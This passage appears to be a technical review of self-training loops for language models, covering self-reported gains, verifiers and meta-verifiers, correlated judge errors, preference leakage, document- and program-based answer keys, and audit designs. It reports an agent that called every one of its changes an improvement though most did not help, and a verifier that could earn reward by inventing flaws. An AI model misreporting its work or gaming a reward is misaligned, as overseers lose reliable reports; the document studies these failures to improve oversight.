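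The experiment compared three gates, each of which decided whether to keep an agent's changes. The first accepted a change if the agent reported an improvement. The second used a stronger model, which read the changed files and its own earlier verdicts and had instructions to reject changes that lacked good evidence. The third accepted a change only if the simulator recorded more sign-ups. If a gate rejected a change, the system restored the previous version. Each gate had three runs of six cycles, and the pages started at about 33 sign-ups.

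| Gate | Useless or harmful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent rated its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes brought no gain or reduced sign-ups. In one run, it raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by removing steps and writing a clearer page. It then added user praise and a testimonial, among other things, and sign-ups fell to 91, but it recorded six improvements in a row. The stronger model could partly tell good changes from bad, but 44% of the changes it accepted did not help. The simulator's acceptance rates are perfect by definition, because its sign-up count also determines which changes were helpful.

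To see whether the stronger model lacked skill or information, Park and Choi gave it a task with five visible requirements, such as an email field and exactly three steps. The model accepted every change that met another requirement and rejected the rest. Half of the changes accepted on the agent's own report were still useless, because that gate never checked the requirements. In another test on the sign-up task, the agent received only the simulator gate's decision to accept or reject each change, not the number of sign-ups. Final sign-ups averaged 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback, so the benefit seems to come mainly from rejecting bad changes.

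The idea for the experiment came from a real web service, where an agent loop ran for about six weeks and accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated. Over that period, records outside the loop showed no growth in visits, sign-ups or payments. The web service was a single anonymous case without a control. The experiment is a small pilot with simulated users, so the size of the effect depends on how the researchers designed the simulator. An outside measure can also reward the wrong thing. The simulator counted removing email verification as an improvement, while the stronger model reasonably flagged that this change would let in unverified accounts.

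### A model trained to admit its mistakes

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a model can learn to assess its own work. The Chinese company DeepSeek wanted a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which a computer can't check automatically. When the researchers asked an early version to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

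The researchers had trained the verifier on proofs that mathematical experts had scored 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal ones. For each proof, the verifier described any problems and gave a score, and it earned more reward the closer its score was to the expert's. It could therefore earn reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the reasons. To prevent this, the experts also graded the verifier's descriptions, and the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" on those grades to check whether the problems were real. After they added this check to the reward, the average quality of the descriptions rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so the figure is not independent of the training.

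The model that writes proofs then had to assess each one too. Leaving aside a check on formatting, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\left(1 - |s' - s|\right) m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the model's own score, and $m$ the meta-verifier's score for the model's self-assessment. The table shows the reward when $m$ is 1.

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
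|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that fails to find a proof therefore does better to admit it. But the reward doesn't train the model to express moderate doubt. If it estimates that a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, claiming full marks earns an average of 0.144 for the self-assessment, while giving itself 0.5 earns 0.12.

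"Honest" here also means agreeing with the verifier, so the model loses 0.24 if it reports a flaw that the verifier missed. The experts' grades were therefore important, because they gave the verifier a standard independent of the model's own judgments. Without them, the reward would only have trained the model to agree with another model, possibly one with the same errors.

Human grading became less direct as training went on. In the last two rounds, the system labelled new proofs automatically. The verifier examined each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked any problems it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of them, the proof counted as correct. This method uses the fact that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. But a proof with a flaw that the verifier can't recognize will pass every examination and enter training as correct. Shao and colleagues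 report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no error rate.

Experts also graded the final model's contest entries. Using a large amount of computation, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. The verifier, rather than experts, scored the tests in which proofs improved over successive revisions. The researchers didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the reward for self-assessment, so it is unclear how much that reward contributed.

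### When critique adds information

A critique can improve an answer if it draws on something the model did not use the first time, such as a program's output, a clearer instruction, or a habit of checking learned from people's verdicts. It can also help when a requirement is explicit and easier to check than to meet, a case that *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) separates from other kinds of revision. But even an easy check isn't always reliable. In the task with 30 required concepts, GPT-4 had trouble noticing when only a few were missing, although a simple word search would have identified them.

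Without such a source, another critique may add confidence without improving accuracy. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that its critique approves 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The odds that an approved answer is right are then three to one, or 75%. If ten critiques made independent errors, ten approvals would raise the odds to $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to one. If the critique instead approves the same answers every time, because the same beliefs produce it, the odds stay at three to one. A developer who assumed the errors were independent and trained on answers that passed all ten critiques would expect almost no errors, but a quarter of the training set would be wrong.

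## Judges and checks that do not share the writer's errors

A second judge is useful only if it rejects wrong answers that the first one accepts. Suppose that two judges each accept 30% of wrong answers, and that an answer enters training only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of wrong answers get through. If both judges accept exactly the same ones, 30% still get through. In general, the share is

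$$P(\text{both accept}) = 0.09 + 0.21\,\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two judges' verdicts on wrong answers. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 19.5%.

Adding judges can't remove an error that they all share. Suppose 20% of wrong answers come from mistaken beliefs that every judge holds, such as that Mercury is the hottest planet, and every judge accepts these answers. Each judge also independently accepts one in eight of the other wrong answers, so a single judge accepts 30% of all wrong answers. Requiring two judges to agree lowers this to about 21%, and requiring three lowers it to just over 20%.

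### How much models' mistakes overlap

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' answers to multiple-choice questions are. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if they were just as accurate but made independent errors, their similarity is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

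For example, two models that each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly would agree on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2/3 = 52\%$ of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, not just its final choice.

Nine judge models then marked written answers by 39 models, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% versus 41%). The judges had only their own knowledge to rely on, so they would be likely to accept mistakes they would have made themselves.

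Among 130 models on a public leaderboard, more accurate models were also more similar to one another. The researchers compared only models from different developers, so the result can't be explained just by similarity among one company's models. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options may be closer to the truth than others, and so attract stronger models. If so, strong models could choose the same wrong answers even without shared training. This is just as harmful in a training loop, because a strong judge will still tend to accept the wrong answers that a strong solver gives.

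Both studies use multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how much the errors of current models overlap in longer answers.

Goel and colleagues also found that a smaller model can be a useful teacher for a larger one if the two make different errors. They trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion, which had first learned each task from correct answers. Averaged over 15 tasks, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The gains were larger on tasks where the two models were less similar beforehand. However, the smaller models' knowledge came partly from the correct answers, so the method did use outside information.

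### Judges related through training data

A judge from another company may still favor the solver if the solver learned from text that the judge wrote. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named after this bias. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 requests, then trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students' answers to new requests.

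The preference leakage score compares the win rates that two judges give the same student. If a student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other student's teacher is, its average win rate is 50%, and the rate from its own teacher is 20% above that average. The score is the mean of this excess across the two students.

For students based on Mistral-7B, the bias score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and almost exactly zero with GPT-4o and Llama. The bias is therefore common but not universal. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

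| Judge's relation to the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers to the same requests | 19.3% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers to other requests | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

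The score was almost as high when the judge's influence had passed through an intermediate model. A developer who wants an independent judge therefore needs to know where the solver's training data came from, which many companies do not disclose.

The judges were no better than chance at recognizing their own students' text. Their preference seems to come partly from style and layout, because the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini roughly halved when another model rewrote the answers to remove either one. The bias was 23.6% when the students learned to reproduce a teacher's answers, but 5.2% when they learned from a teacher's choices between pairs of answers.

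Mathematical questions showed the least preference leakage, so a related judge is probably a greater risk for essays than for math problems. The leakage score doesn't show which judge is right, because it compares the judges with each other and not with people.

### Documents that the solver can't see

An answer key based on a document can contain information that the model lacks. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds a training loop on this idea. The proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question and an answer key based on it. The solver, which has the same weights as the proposer, has to answer without the passage.

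The method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eleven tests from 35.8% to 44.9%, while R-Zero reached 39.5%. Across four models, the gains ranged from 5.7 to 11.9 points. In a separate comparison, the method reached 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. The documents helped, but more than half of the improvement over the original model occurred without them.

The model can still write a wrong answer key if it misreads the passage. For example, if a passage says that Mercury is closest to the Sun but Venus is hotter, the model might ask which planet is hotter and give "Mercury" as the answer. The automatic checks cover only the format of the question and answer, so this key would pass.

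The proposer's reward may even favour some misreadings over others. It is highest when half of the solver's attempts match the key:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(v - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right), \qquad v = p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that match. With eight attempts, a question earns 1 if four match, 0.37 if one matches and 0.04 if none do. A misreading that the solver never repeats therefore earns almost nothing, while one that it repeats half the time earns the maximum. The reward also discourages questions about facts that are entirely new to the solver, since none of its attempts will match the key.

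Harder questions also depend more on the proposer's own reasoning. Early in training, the proposer used a passage about the solar system to write a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later it used the same passage to write a question about how far away a star must be for an imaginary moon to cover it exactly. The passage gives most of the figures, but the proposer had to work out the answer. It did so correctly, but a reasoning mistake could have put a wrong answer in the answer key.

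Liu and colleagues found that a fixed solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% on questions from later versions of the proposer. They take this as a sign that the questions became harder. More wrong answer keys would also have lowered the success rate, so people would need to check a sample of the keys to tell the two explanations apart.

*DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) uses documents to produce the answer key in a separate step. It first trains the proposer to write questions at three levels of difficulty, then freezes it. A copy of the solver, called the teacher, answers each question eight times with access to the document. The teacher's most common answer becomes the key, and the solver learns to reach that answer without the document. The teacher's weights change along with the solver's.

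DARC raised average scores by 10.9 points across three models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average over nine tests rose from 41.9% to 52.2%. SPICE averaged 50.2% on the same tests when Fan and colleagues ran it, and 51.4% according to the scores its developers reported, so DARC's lead is 2.0 or 0.8 points.

The document helped less than one might expect. When the researchers replaced the teacher's answers with an ordinary majority vote, Qwen3-4B-Base's average fell by only 1.7 points in mathematics and 0.5 in general reasoning. When the document changed how well the same model did on a question, it improved the result only 50.9% of the time. For documents longer than 5,000 tokens, the figure was 39.2%, so they hurt more often than they helped. A larger, instruction-tuned model averaged 53.9%.

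The vote also does little to remove doubtful answer keys. The method keeps a question if at least 30% of the teacher's answers agree, or three out of eight. On a question with four options, a teacher that guessed at random would pass about 96% of the time, because it fails only if each option gets exactly two votes. A stricter threshold would remove more guesses, but it would not remove a misreading that the teacher repeats every time.

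### What running a program establishes

*Absolute Zero* gets its answer key by running the proposer's program. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. To check an input the solver has found, the computer runs the program again and accepts any input that gives the required output, so a question can have several valid answers.

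Zhao and colleagues began training with a single program that returned its input unchanged. For Qwen2.5 coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the average programming and mathematics score rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 23.9% to 39.1% in mathematics, although it had trained only on programming tasks. These gains are good evidence that a model can learn a lot from questions it wrote itself if something other than the model determines the answers.

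Before a task enters training, the system checks that the program runs, avoids certain packages that could damage the computer, and gives the same output twice. A program that simulates a coin toss still passes the last check half the time. More importantly, a task with a correct output may still teach the solver nothing. For example, a program that adds 1 to a number a hundred times passes every check.

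The checks also don't establish that a program does what its description claims. Suppose the proposer writes a program that returns the planet closest to the Sun and describes it as finding the hottest planet. Python will confirm that the program outputs "Mercury", even though the hottest planet is Venus. When the solver has to write a program from examples, it also receives the proposer's description, and the system doesn't restrict what that description says.

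The proposer's reward can't make up for this. It is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise rises with the solver's failure rate. An irrelevant or badly described task can therefore earn a high reward. The solver's reward depends on its answer, not its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a Llama model trained this way sometimes produced worrying chains of thought, and called for further work on safety.

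Running the program is still the strongest of these checks when a task can be written as a program. In *Survive or Collapse*, a similar check kept training stable even when the solver's own reward came from agreement. This kind of check may not be possible for tasks such as writing a letter or answering a historical question.

### A small amount of human data

People can supply the missing knowledge directly, and a loop may need only a few of their answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, a method that adds a small set of labelled examples to a loop like R-Zero. The examples were either 1% (about 2,300) or 5% (about 11,600) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers gathered from the web.

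The proposer receives up to five of these examples each time it writes a question, which steers it toward questions like those people ask. The solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions, with extra weight on the human ones. The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The last column is for a model trained on the whole collection.

| Model | Before | R-Zero | R-Few, 1% | R-Few, 5% | All 232,000 examples |
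|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.9 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.9 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

R-Few scored between 1.4 and 3.0 points higher than R-Zero. With 5% of the examples, the larger model did slightly better than the one trained on all of them, but the smaller model was still 3.6 points behind. Yu and colleagues also added a short warm-up stage to teach the proposer the required format, so the human examples may not explain the whole gain over R-Zero.

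The generated questions still use the majority answer as the answer key. The human examples can steer the proposer back towards sensible questions and teach the solver some correct answers, but they don't correct a wrong majority answer on a generated question. They may also miss a blind spot. If the blind spot affects one question in 1,000, a random sample of 2,300 has about a 10% chance of missing it. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance is about 79%.

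DARC reports a more recent comparison that uses a full set of human data rather than a small one. Fan and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on human-labelled mathematics problems, then on their generated questions. The second stage raised the model's average from 65.5% to 66.7% in mathematics and from 33.2% to 34.4% in general reasoning. The same base model trained only on the generated questions reached 66.7% and 34.1%, so the human data made almost no difference to the final scores. These averages can't show whether the human data corrected particular errors.

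Human labels can also correct the judge. Li and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers that people had compared, where one answer in each pair came from a model related to GPT-4. At first, the judge's rate of wrongly favouring the related model was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly favouring the other model. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples reduced this gap to 7.3 points, but neither paraphrasing the answers nor asking the judge to avoid the bias helped. A few hundred human verdicts may therefore be more useful for measuring and adjusting a judge than as extra training examples, though nobody seems to have compared the two uses in the same loop.

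### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Another approach removes the judge. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, adapted majority voting to translations and summaries, which rarely match word for word. The model writes 64 answers to each request, and a small separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The score of answer $j$ is its average similarity to the others:

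$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k \neq j} \cos(e_j, e_k)$$

where $e_j$ is the embedding of answer $j$ and $N$ is the number of answers. Before scoring, the method groups similar answers and keeps only the largest group. The answers with the highest and lowest scores in that group then form a pair for preference training.

The researchers compared semantic voting with self-judging on six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic voting usually did better, mostly because self-judging sometimes failed badly. With Llama-8B, self-judging lowered a standard score for French-to-English translation (BLEU) from 24.3 to 11.5, while semantic voting raised it slightly to 24.7. Rewarding the model's confidence sometimes worked better than semantic voting but was less reliable. Semantic voting took at most a few percent of the time that either of the other methods needed to produce scores.

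This method removes the judge's taste and leniency, but it keeps errors that most of the answers share. Suppose seven of ten translations turn "four-month-old mice" into "four mice" and the other three are right. If the similarity is 0.95 between two translations of the same kind and 0.80 between a wrong one and a right one, each wrong translation scores 0.81 and each right one 0.75. Training then favours the wrong translations. If the method puts the two kinds in separate groups, it discards the right translations before scoring. The ensemble that Tan and colleagues used in place of a single model's vote has the same weakness when all its copies start with the same error.

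### An audit for a self-training loop

Some errors will get through any of these checks, and a rising test average won't show where they are. An audit needs a sample of questions and answers that people have checked and that the loop never trains on. The checkers should not see the model's answer key or the judge's verdict before they finish. At least two people should check each item, since even researchers can disagree about whether a question is answerable.

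Part of the sample should stay fixed. In every round, the current gate and judge process these same questions and answers, so any change in their verdicts comes from the model. For each kind of question, the developer records how often the gate accepts bad questions and rejects good ones, and how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. In the earlier example with two kinds of question, the developer would have seen before training began that, in the blind spot, the judge accepted 95% of wrong answers and only 80% of right ones.

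A fixed sample can't contain flaws that the proposer has just learned to produce, so people should also check some new questions from each round, including some that the gate rejected. For example, if the proposer writes 10,000 questions and the gate keeps 4,000, people could check 200 of the kept questions and 200 of the rejected ones.

| Gate's decision | Good questions found | Bad questions found | Estimated good questions | Estimated bad questions |
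|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept (4,000) | 170 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 3,400 | 600 |
| Rejected (6,000) | 80 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 2,400 | 3,600 |

The gate accepted 600 of the 4,200 bad questions, or 14%, and rejected 2,400 of the 5,800 good ones, or 41%. Someone who checked only the accepted questions would find that 85% were good, but would not see how many good ones the gate had rejected. If the rejected good questions were mostly difficult, the solver would also lose the practice it needed most.

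Testing each round's solver on the questions from every other round helps to separate changes in the solver from changes in the questions. Fan and colleagues did this for R-Zero and found that the questions did not get steadily harder. The fourth round's questions were easier for every solver than the third's, and the fifth round's were harder again. Fan and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2's answers as the key, so they would have missed any errors that it shares with R-Zero. A stronger model can cheaply audit more questions, but people should check some of its answers too.

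The sample must be large enough for each kind of question, not just overall. If people check 100 accepted answers of one kind and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%. It also makes sense to check more of the questions on which all of the model's attempts agree. Those answers rank as the most reliable in a vote, so mistakes among them are the least likely to be caught any other way.
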